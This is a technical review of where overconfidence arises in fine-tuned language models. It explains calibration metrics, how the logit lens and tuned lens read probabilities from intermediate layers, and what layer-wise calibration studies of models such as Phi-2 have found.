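# Where overconfidence arises in the layers of fine-tuned language models

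## Calibration, overconfidence and the path from hidden state to probability

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability it gives to an answer can serve as its confidence in that answer. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, then fine-tune it on instructions, human preferences or both to produce the aligned model behind a chatbot. This second phase, called post-training, usually improves the answers but also tends to push their probabilities higher than their accuracy justifies.

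Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.4, and the aligned model built from it gives the same answer 0.95. Both models pass the question through the same number of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to the result of the layer before. Which layers produce the difference? If only the last few raise the probability, then a probability read from a slightly earlier layer might be more reliable, and a repair could leave most of the model unchanged. If the change is spread across all the layers, there is little reason to expect either.

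### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are correct, so 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 should be right. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Calibration is separate from accuracy, and it describes a set of answers, not a single one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to check.

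The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In an example set of 100 answers, 60 have confidence 0.95, and 42 of these are right, an accuracy of 0.70. The other 40 have confidence 0.55, and 22 are right, an accuracy of 0.55. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.25 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15, all of it from the 0.95 bin. ECE depends on where the bin edges fall, and a model can get an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy (0.64 here).

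The Brier score is harder to game. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. The 100 answers score 0.2625. Relabelling the confident bin from 0.95 to 0.70 lowers the score to 0.225. Assigning 0.64 to every answer gives 0.2304, which is better than the original but slightly worse than the relabelled version, because the relabelled version still separates the two groups.

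AUROC measures that separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 100 answers it is about 0.58, and the relabelling doesn't change it because AUROC uses only the order of the scores.

All three measures require a single confidence for each answer, and researchers calculate it differently when an answer is longer than one token. Some combine the token probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.45, the geometric mean is 0.67 and the plain average is 0.70. Others sample many answers and count how often the most common one appears, or ask the model to state its confidence in words, which can differ from its token probabilities. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same questions.

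### From hidden state to probability

Most current language models are transformers. To follow one prediction through a transformer, start at the last token of the question. The model looks up a vector for that token, a list of a few thousand numbers, and this vector starts the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part transforms what is already at this position. After layer $l$ the stream is

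$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{feedforward}^{(l)}$$

Three steps turn the final stream into probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, write them in one line, which for the last layer $L$ reads

$$p = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(h^{(L)})\bigr)$$

RMSNorm, the final normalisation, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ holds one row per vocabulary token, and the product of a row with the normalised stream is that token's logit, a score that can be any real number. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, so that the results are positive and add up to one. (Researchers can apply the same steps to an earlier layer, with or without a trained correction, and these readouts are the tuned lens and the logit lens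 of the next section.)

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. With two tokens, the probability of the leading one is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the logit margin, the gap between the largest and second-largest logit. A margin of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and a margin of 4 gives 0.98. With a full vocabulary, the remaining probability is split among all the other tokens, but adding $\delta$ to one logit still multiplies that token's odds by $e^{\delta}$. Raising the probability of the wrong answer in the opening example from 0.4 to 0.95 therefore takes an increase of about 3.35 in its logit if all other logits stay the same.

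The residual stream is a sum, and the normalisation divides the whole sum by a single number, so the margin between two tokens splits into one contribution per layer. It therefore makes sense to ask which layers the 3.35 points could come from. But the layer that adds the margin may not be the layer whose weights fine-tuning changed, since a small change in layer 10 can alter the input to layer 28 and hence its output. Fine-tuning can also leave the stream unchanged and change the normalisation weights or the unembedding instead.

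### What each stage of training optimises

Post-training combines several methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in example responses, using the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model is trained to predict their choices, and the language model is then adjusted toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring each against the probability the model gave it before DPO began. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct.

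Training with cross-entropy loss favours calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would lower its loss, so training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument applies to pre-training and SFT, provided the model can estimate its confidence before it starts to answer. It does not extend to RLHF, DPO or RLVR, where the loss depends on rewards or preferences and has no term for matching probabilities to observed frequencies. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues that these objectives concentrate probability, because training keeps raising the probability of a response that has even a slight advantage.

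### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, OpenAI sorted the model's probabilities for options A to D into bins and plotted the accuracy in each bin. The plot for the pre-trained GPT-4 lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, but the plot for the post-trained GPT-4 clearly departed from it.

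Few developers have repeated the exercise in public. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and OLMo 3, and found that none reported calibration (they present this as an illustration, not a full survey). The newer evidence comes from outside researchers working on models with public weights. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. It tests the tuned versions both with the base model's plain prompt and with the chat template, which marks turns between user and assistant.

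| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
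| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every tuned model is more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. On average, tuning raises expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 and the chat template adds another 0.027, so most of the increase comes from the weights and would remain if users dropped the chat format. A search through the layers would be pointless if the prompt caused the increase. Under the plain prompt, the effect of tuning ranges from 0.022 for the larger Llama to 0.322 for the smaller Gemma.

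These ECE values cover all four options of each question, as OpenAI's plot does. The four probabilities sum to one, so their average is always 0.25, which is also the share of options that are correct. This version of ECE therefore detects when the model gives too much probability to the options it favours and too little to the others. It is a fair measure of the harm, but it does not directly measure overconfidence in the chosen answer.

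The same pattern appears on free-form questions. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 were worse calibrated than their base models on TriviaQA, and the reliability plots show overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations across four model families, measuring confidence by the share of sampled answers that agree in meaning. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but many tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. Near-certain wrong answers also become far more common after tuning, as the comparison of matched pairs will show.

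The claim that base models are calibrated is still too broad. In the same experiments, base models that reasoned step by step on maths problems became underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that every base model tested on maths benchmarks was systematically overconfident, with ECE above 0.3, and that RLVR made this worse. The claim is safest for short, direct answers, which most of the layer-by-layer work uses.

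### Sharper, less calibrated, less informed

A rise in a model's confidence in a wrong answer from 0.4 to 0.95 can prompt three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model's output distribution has become sharper, that the model has lost its calibration, and that it can no longer distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

An output is sharper when its probability is concentrated on fewer tokens, which is not a fault in itself. If 57 of the 60 confident answers in the worked example had been right, a confidence of 0.95 would have been exactly right, and a model that has learned more should be more confident. A flatter distribution can also lower ECE without improving the match between confidence and correctness. *RL-ARC* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, controls for this by randomly shuffling the model's confidence scores among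 its answers. This leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged. The shuffled scores had higher ECE and Brier scores than the originals, so flatness could not explain the whole improvement. Few of the comparisons between layers include such a check.

Miscalibrated probabilities can still be in the right order. Raising the confident bin from 0.70 to 0.95 increased ECE from 0 to 0.15 but did not change AUROC. As *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) notes, any strictly increasing rescaling of the final probabilities leaves AUROC unchanged, so such rescaling cannot explain a difference in AUROC between two readouts.

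Some overconfidence in aligned models seems to be a matter of the scale of the logits. Tan and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on labelled answers. On TriviaQA it cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.173 to 0.023, and that of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 0.341 to 0.090. On MMLU it barely helped the same Qwen model, lowering its ECE from 0.257 to 0.226. The Qwen model may still not have lost information there, because a single number cannot correct a distortion that differs from question to question, even when a more flexible correction could.

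When information is lost, confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. If 64 of 100 answers were correct and all 100 had confidence 0.95, AUROC would be 0.5. Relabelling them all as 0.64 would bring ECE to zero but wouldn't show which answers to trust. Huang and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, barely above chance, in instruction-tuned ones.

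But semantic entropy can flag an error only if the samples disagree. In the tuned models, 68.4% of the near-certain errors were rigid, meaning that repeated sampling produced the same invented name. When nearly all samples agree, right and wrong answers both score close to zero, although their token probabilities may still differ. Xie and colleagues measured confidence from those probabilities, over either the answer options or a yes-or-no check of the model's own answer. In five post-trained models, average AUROC across seven tasks ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 and ECE from 0.11 to 0.26, so the models' confidence was clearly miscalibrated but still informative. The tasks differ, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but the collapse to 0.51 looks at least partly like a failure of the sampling method.

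Calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, for confidence stated in words, standard reinforcement learning improved ECE and the Brier score during training while AUROC fell.

If the late layers cause overconfidence merely by stretching the logits, correcting the output may be enough, and there is little need to examine the hidden states. If the output has lost a ranking that some earlier layer still holds, a readout of that layer should have a higher AUROC than the final probabilities. A lower ECE would be weak evidence of this, because intermediate readouts are often flatter than the final one, and flatness alone can lower the ECE of an overconfident model.

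## What the logit lens and the tuned lens measure

To compare the confidence of layer 20 with that of the final output, researchers need a probability for layer 20. The model doesn't compute one, because it applies its unembedding only to the last layer's residual stream. Researchers compute it themselves, usually with a logit lens or a tuned lens, and their choice of method affects how confident the layer appears.

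### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own output step to the stream after an earlier layer $l$:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U \cdot \text{Norm}(h^{(l)})\bigr)$$

Norm is the model's final normalisation, which is RMSNorm in most recent models and LayerNorm in many older ones. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. The logit lens needs no training. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) recounts how the blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that the distributions it gave for GPT-2 converged fairly steadily on the final one from layer to layer.

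The final stream equals $h^{(l)}$ plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens treats those additions as zero. This can go wrong if the additions are far from zero on average, because the model then relies on a constant that the logit lens omits. It can also fail if layer $l$ writes information along directions that the unembedding doesn't read. Layers only add to the stream, which somewhat favors keeping the same coordinates throughout. But the training loss depends only on the final output, so nothing forces intermediate states to use the coordinates that the unembedding reads.

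In several models, the logit lens fails to show a meaningful prediction at some layers. On a sample passage, it produced no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token the model had just read. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports the same behaviour in the earliest layers of Mamba, a recurrent network that uses one matrix both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. A high probability in such a layer does not measure confidence in an answer.

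Belrose and colleagues also measured a lens's bias. They averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the final output, and took the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages. For distributions $p$ and $q$, the KL divergence is $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, which is zero only if they are identical. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias of the logit lens was 4 or 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two open models of very different size, differed by 0.0068 bits.

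A biased readout can still rank answers usefully. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) applied the logit lens to eight base models and three instruction-tuned ones. To get around the bias in a two-class task, they checked whether the right label's probability was above its own median over the dataset. Their name for this score, calibrated accuracy, has little to do with calibration in the sense used here, because the score ignores the level of the probability. When the examples in the prompt carried false labels, reading GPT-J after layer 16 raised this accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. The middle layers held information that the output had lost, but the experiment didn't test whether their probabilities were trustworthy.

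### Uncertainty or a change of coordinates

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and only two directions in the residual stream matter. The first is the difference between the unembedding's rows for A and B, and it determines the logit margin between them. The second is perpendicular to the first. Ignoring normalisation, a state of (4, 0) gives A a logit margin of 4 and a probability of 0.98.

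Now let layer 12 produce the state (0, 4) when the evidence favours A that strongly, and let a later layer move the 4 from the second direction to the first. At layer 12 the logit lens computes a margin of 0 and a probability of 0.5. A trained map that swaps the two coordinates recovers the margin of 4:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

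Someone who plotted only the logit lens would conclude that the model was uncertain at layer 12 and became confident later, although the later layer added no evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in real networks, where an early layer may store information orthogonal to the unembedding and the logit lens then tends to return gibberish or a nearly flat distribution. According to the book, the method is informative mainly in the final third of a network.

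The logit lens can mislead even in the final third of the layers. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of hidden states (which entries vary, and which vary together) between pairs of layers in Pythia 12B. The covariances differed more between layers that were farther apart, and they often changed sharply at the final layer. A jump in logit-lens confidence in the last layer or two may therefore reflect a switch into the unembedding's coordinates rather than a late rise in the model's confidence. If so, the flatter readouts before the jump could have a lower ECE just because the hidden states were not yet in those coordinates.

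### The tuned lens

The tuned lens puts a trained affine map, a matrix and a constant vector, in front of the same output step:

$$p^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U \cdot \text{Norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\bigr)$$

The vector $b_l$ can approximate the later layers' average contribution, and the matrix $A_l$ can map information into the final layer's coordinates. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the effect as a better match to the unembedding in both direction and magnitude. Magnitude matters because the logit margin between two answers depends on how far the state extends along the direction that separates them.

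Every layer has its own map, and the model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts the map to minimise the average divergence from the model's final distribution:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Belrose and colleagues started each map at the identity, so the untrained lens is identical to the logit lens. They trained each map for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, on held-out pre-training text where they could get it. They used the model's final output as the target, rather than correct answers, so that the lens would have no incentive to learn anything beyond what the model had learned.

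On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, so lower is better. The tuned lens also had much lower bias and produced usable predictions from GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Paulo and colleagues found that it also had lower perplexity than the logit lens on the recurrent networks Mamba and RWKV.

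A lens can predict well without relying on the same information as the model. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most changed the lens's output when the component along them was set to its average value. They then made the same changes in the running model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

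A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the ten or so most influential directions with values from another input and compared how the lens's distribution and the model's distribution moved. The two moved in more similar directions at later layers, and the tuned lens did somewhat better than the logit lens throughout. But the measure is a cosine similarity, which by design ignores the size of both movements, so a lens that doubled every logit margin would get the same score. These tests support the tuned lens as a guide to what the model is about to predict, but they provide much less evidence about whether the lens's confidence has the right scale.

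### A forecast of the final output

In the coordinate example, the trained map recovers a margin of 4 because the final margin is 4. If fine-tuning doubled the unembedding and changed nothing else, the same evidence would produce a final margin of 8, and a lens trained on the new model would return 8 from the unchanged state at layer 12.

The loss explains why. Of all possible readouts of a state $h$, the one with the lowest expected KL divergence is the average of the final distributions over every input that leads to that state:

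$$q^*(v \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p_{\text{final}}(v) \mid h^{(l)} = h\,\bigr]$$

An affine map can only approximate this average, but training moves it closer. The tuned lens therefore forecasts the final output. Its uncertainty is about what the remaining layers will do, not whether the answer is right. If the final output is overconfident, the forecast will tend to be too.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that the tuned lens's learned maps can hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output. It cites evidence from 2026 that the tuned lens skips over intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

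At early layers, the tuned lens has little information on which to base its forecast. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that tuned lenses favour very common tokens at these layers, whereas the logit lens mostly returns rare ones, which the paper attributes to a decoding failure. It also tested whether the common tokens were a by-product of bias learned in training, and concluded that they reflected the information in the layers. The formula is consistent with that conclusion, because if a state holds little information about a particular sentence, the average final distribution is mostly common words. Such a distribution does not necessarily indicate doubt about an answer, since the model may not have begun to compute one by that layer.

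The tuned lens doesn't always reproduce the final output. Belrose and colleagues repeated the false-label experiment on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens is useless. On SICK, a dataset of sentence comparisons, accuracy under false labels peaked at roughly 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance at the last layer. The lens could differ from the output perhaps because it was trained on ordinary text, which seldom involves copying false labels from a prompt. A lens trained on the questions used to test calibration could more easily learn to reproduce the model's overconfidence.

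### Which lens to use on two models

This matters most when researchers compare a base model with its aligned version. In a constructed example with two-option questions, the base model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. Fine-tuning multiplies the unembedding by about 3.5 and changes nothing else, so the two models have identical residual streams at every layer. The aligned model makes the same choices and is still right 70% of the time, but it gives them a probability of 0.95. At layer 20, the stream favours the model's final answer on 80% of questions and the other answer on 20%, and these rates don't depend on whether the final answer is correct.

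A sound comparison should find no difference at layer 20. These are the probabilities each lens would ideally give to the answer that layer 20 favours:

| Lens at layer 20 | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| A separate tuned lens for each model | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The base model's map, with each model's own unembedding | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| The base model's map and unembedding for both | 0.62 | 0.62 |
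| A lens trained on correct answers | 0.62 | 0.62 |

A separate lens for the aligned model averages that model's final probabilities, giving 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The top answer at layer 20 is right only 62% of the time, so the layer appears overconfident by 0.15, even though fine-tuning did not change it. This gap is smaller than the output's 0.25 only because the lens cannot predict the model's final answer with certainty, so it is not evidence that layer 20 is better calibrated.

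Reusing the base model's map removes this effect, but only if the base model's unembedding comes with it. With the aligned model's own unembedding, the readout multiplies the margin at layer 20 by 3.5 as well and returns 0.85. A plain logit lens has the same problem, since it too uses each model's own unembedding. Running the base map with both unembeddings is informative for that reason: any difference between the two readouts of the aligned model comes from the output matrix. (The final normalisation's learned weights need the same treatment if fine-tuning changed them.)

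If fine-tuning has changed the coordinates of the hidden states, a map borrowed from the base model misreads the fine-tuned model and can return a falsely flat distribution. Belrose and colleagues tested this with LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA on instructions. They applied LLaMA's maps to Vicuna, used Vicuna's own unembedding, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. On a dataset of conversations, they found no significant difference in KL divergence from Vicuna's final output. On general text, the borrowed lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

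This result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models from 2023, and it involves instruction tuning rather than the preference tuning at issue here. The tolerance is also loose. A token of English text averages about four bytes, so 0.3 bits per byte is more than 1 bit per token, while the KL divergence between giving an answer a probability of 0.95 and giving it 0.70 is only 0.29 bits. A borrowed lens could therefore pass the test on general text and still have an error in confidence as large as the change from fine-tuning.

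Training the lens on correct answers avoids copying the model's overconfidence. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They fed six open models long sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose exact next-symbol probabilities can be calculated, and trained a lens at every layer against those probabilities. For most combinations of model and process, the lenses came closer to the true probabilities than the model's own output did. So the residual streams contained predictive information that was not fully reflected in the output.

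Ordinary questions come with one correct answer and no true distribution, but researchers can still train a lens on the answers with cross-entropy, as they would a classifier (a later section covers classifiers built on lens features). The lens then becomes a new predictor, which may learn things the model never used. Its training also favours calibration, so a low ECE is weak evidence about the layer itself. If fine-tuning had tripled the margin at layer 20, a lens retrained on correct answers would shrink it again and still return 0.62, so it would miss the change. This method is suitable for testing what information a layer holds, provided that the comparison includes an equally trained lens at the final layer. To find where the sharpness arises, it is better to use the base model's map and unembedding, as long as a separate check shows that the coordinates haven't shifted.

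### The final normalisation

Some implementations multiply the hidden state by the unembedding without normalising it first. RMSNorm would divide the hidden state by its root-mean-square size $r$. If the learned weights are folded into the unembedding, skipping this division makes every logit $r$ times as large, which is equivalent to using a softmax temperature of $1/r$.

Omitting the normalisation is a problem because $r$ changes with depth, usually growing as the layers add to the stream. Suppose the normalised margin is 2 at every layer, which gives a probability of 0.88. If $r$ is 0.5 at layer 8 and 3 at layer 28, the unnormalised margins are 1 and 6, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.998. A plot would show confidence rising through the network even though only the length of the vector had changed. Because $r$ also varies from question to question, the omission can alter AUROC too,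 and if fine-tuning lengthens the stream, it can create a difference between base and aligned models. Halawi and colleagues kept the normalisation in their lens, but one 2026 study of base and aligned models gives inconsistent formulas, so the problem may affect the matched comparisons.

Keeping the normalisation doesn't make all layers comparable either. Hidden states often contain a few entries far larger than the rest, and these are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues saw two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance. If a stream has 4,096 entries of typical size 1, adding one entry of size 200 raises the root-mean-square size from 1 to about 3.3. If that entry has no bearing on the two answers, normalisation then shrinks a margin of 4 between them to 1.2, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.77. If a later layer cancels the large entry,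 logit-lens confidence will rise again without any new evidence.

### How far the two lenses agree

The differences between the logit lens and the tuned lens would matter much less if both gave the same probabilities in practice. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement that looks almost perfect. The researchers used the logit lens to find when a model settles on an answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. As a check, they trained tuned lenses and compared whether each lens showed the model already favouring the correct answer at each step. The lenses agreed on 99.2% to 100% of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark, covering Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

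In their main analysis, Li and colleagues label the model as committed once the correct answer's probability exceeds 0.3. A logit lens probability of 0.35 and a tuned lens probability of 0.97 therefore count as agreement, although the first would suggest serious doubt and the second near-certainty. Agreement is also easy to reach when most steps lie far from the cut-off on the same side. This binary label is reasonable for their purpose of identifying when the model commits, but a check on confidence would have to compare the two probabilities for the same answer and report ECE and AUROC under both lenses.

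The tuned lenses in this check were also trained on only 30 examples. For a model with 4,096 entries in its stream, each layer's matrix has nearly 17 million numbers, so maps that started at the identity may have stayed close to the logit lens. Both lenses apply at most an affine map before the same output step, so their agreement can't test the logit lens's assumption of linearity, although Li and colleagues conclude that this assumption introduces no systematic bias. Patchscopes, a more independent method that inserts a hidden state into a separate run of the model and has the model decode it, agreed with the logit lens less than the tuned lenses did. It matched the logit lens on about 75% of steps, and in nearly all the disagreements only Patchscopes detected the answer.

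Other results are mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced its logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no sign that the choice of lens mattered much, though it describes the test as exploratory and used a single random seed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained its lenses on 100 million tokens and found large differences. On geography questions, switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens raised its score for how well a linear readout detects the answer from 0.002 to 0.576 at layer 27 of a Qwen model, and from 0.260 to 0.698 at layer 22 of a Gemma model. Gemma's final layer remained anomalous even with the tuned lens.

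The tuned lens's training doesn't always make it a better readout than the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) tested both on the tokens that represent images in vision-language models, and the tuned lens was worse on three of four models. On one of them it helped in early layers but cut the share of interpretable tokens by 31 to 44 percentage points in layers 24 to 31, where most claims about overconfidence are made. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used each lens to pick the layer at which adding a vector to the stream would best steer Gemma's output. The logit lens found the best or nearly the best layer for four of five kinds of task, and the tuned lens did so for only one. The added vector has to pass through the model's own normalisation and unembedding without the learned map that the tuned lens applies.

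## Layer-by-layer calibration in single models

The simplest way to look for overconfidence in one model's layers is to read an answer from every layer and plot accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) against depth. In the language models that researchers have plotted this way, ECE falls over the last few layers. If those layers made the model overconfident, ECE would be low in the middle of the network and rise toward the output.

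### Phi-2 and three larger models

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the logit lens to four models with 32 layers each, numbered 0 to 31. They focused on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model without instruction or preference tuning. The other three, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, were probably also base versions, since their names lack the usual "Instruct" or "Chat". Most questions came from MMLU. Each prompt listed four options and ended with "Answer:", so that the model's next token should be a letter.

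On the humanities questions, Phi-2's accuracy stays near the chance level of 25% until layer 22, then climbs and levels off around layer 26. ECE peaks near layer 28 and falls to 0.0345 at the output, where accuracy is 47%. A second plot of the same model and subject group ends at an ECE of 0.085 and an accuracy of 49%, so the shape of the curve is more certain than its end point. Joshi and colleagues divide the curve into three phases. The model first forms its decision, then becomes overconfident, and finally enters a confidence-correction phase, in which ECE falls while accuracy hardly changes.

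For the science and maths questions, their reliability plots give exact figures:

| Layer of Phi-2 | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.214 | 0.917 | 0.703 |
| 22 | 0.215 | 0.963 | 0.748 |
| 24 | 0.398 | 0.744 | 0.346 |
| 26 | 0.436 | 0.725 | 0.289 |
| 28 | 0.442 | 0.772 | 0.330 |
| 29 | 0.439 | 0.716 | 0.277 |
| 30 | 0.452 | 0.676 | 0.224 |
| 31 (output) | 0.446 | 0.504 | 0.059 |

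ECE almost exactly equals confidence minus accuracy in every row, so the error is overconfidence. The rise that the second phase is named for is only 0.04, between layers 26 and 28. The fall after it is 0.27, of which 0.165 occurs in the last layer.

ECE is highest at layers 20 to 22, before the model can answer the questions. Accuracy barely changes there while confidence exceeds 0.9, probably because the lens picks the same letter on nearly every question. Joshi and colleagues describe using the probabilities of the option letters as the model's distribution over the choices, and the chance-level accuracy in early layers is consistent with this. Rescaling those probabilities to sum to 1 can turn a trivial preference into near-certainty. If the lens gives A a probability of 0.02 and the other three letters 0.002 between them, A's rescaled probability is 0.91, even though the lens gives 98%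 of the original probability to tokens that aren't answers.

The other three models also show a late rise and fall in ECE on MMLU, but they settle on their answers at quite different depths:

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | layer 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
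| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |

Llama-3-8B reaches its final accuracy at layer 17, eight layers before ECE starts to rise, whereas in Llama-2-7B ECE starts to rise before accuracy levels off. ECE still peaks at layer 27 or 28 in all four models, so its subsequent fall seems tied to the end of the network rather than to the point where accuracy levels off.

Taken literally, the logit lens shows what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing, and in that sense Phi-2's last layers lower its confidence. If the three other letters share the remaining probability equally, the logit margin roughly halves between layer 28 and the output, from 2.3 (a confidence of 0.772) to 1.1 (a confidence of 0.504). The late layers could be reducing this margin directly, or they could be adding unrelated content that lengthens the residual stream vector, so that the final normalisation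 shrinks the margin. A later section describes neurons that have this second effect.

It's less clear that the model was overconfident at layer 28 in any useful sense. The later layers always run, and nothing in training requires the margins at layer 28 to have the right scale, so they may have no meaning as probabilities. In that case, the word "correction" is misleading, because there was no mistake to repair. Joshi and colleagues chose the logit lens because it adds no trained classifier, but the mismatch of coordinates remains and can be sharpest at the final layer. A tuned lens wouldn't show whether the overshoot was real, because at layer 28 it would tend to predict the output's well-calibrated probabilities either way.

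The choice of lens can also shift the accuracy curve. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the tuned lens with the logit lens on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. After the eighth layer, the top token was right 24.6% of the time under the tuned lens and 17.0% under the logit lens. Both reached 39.0% at the last layer. Accuracy rose with depth under both lenses, but part of the steep late rise under the logit lens came from the lens itself. If the same is true of Phi-2, its answers may settle somewhat earlier than layer 26.

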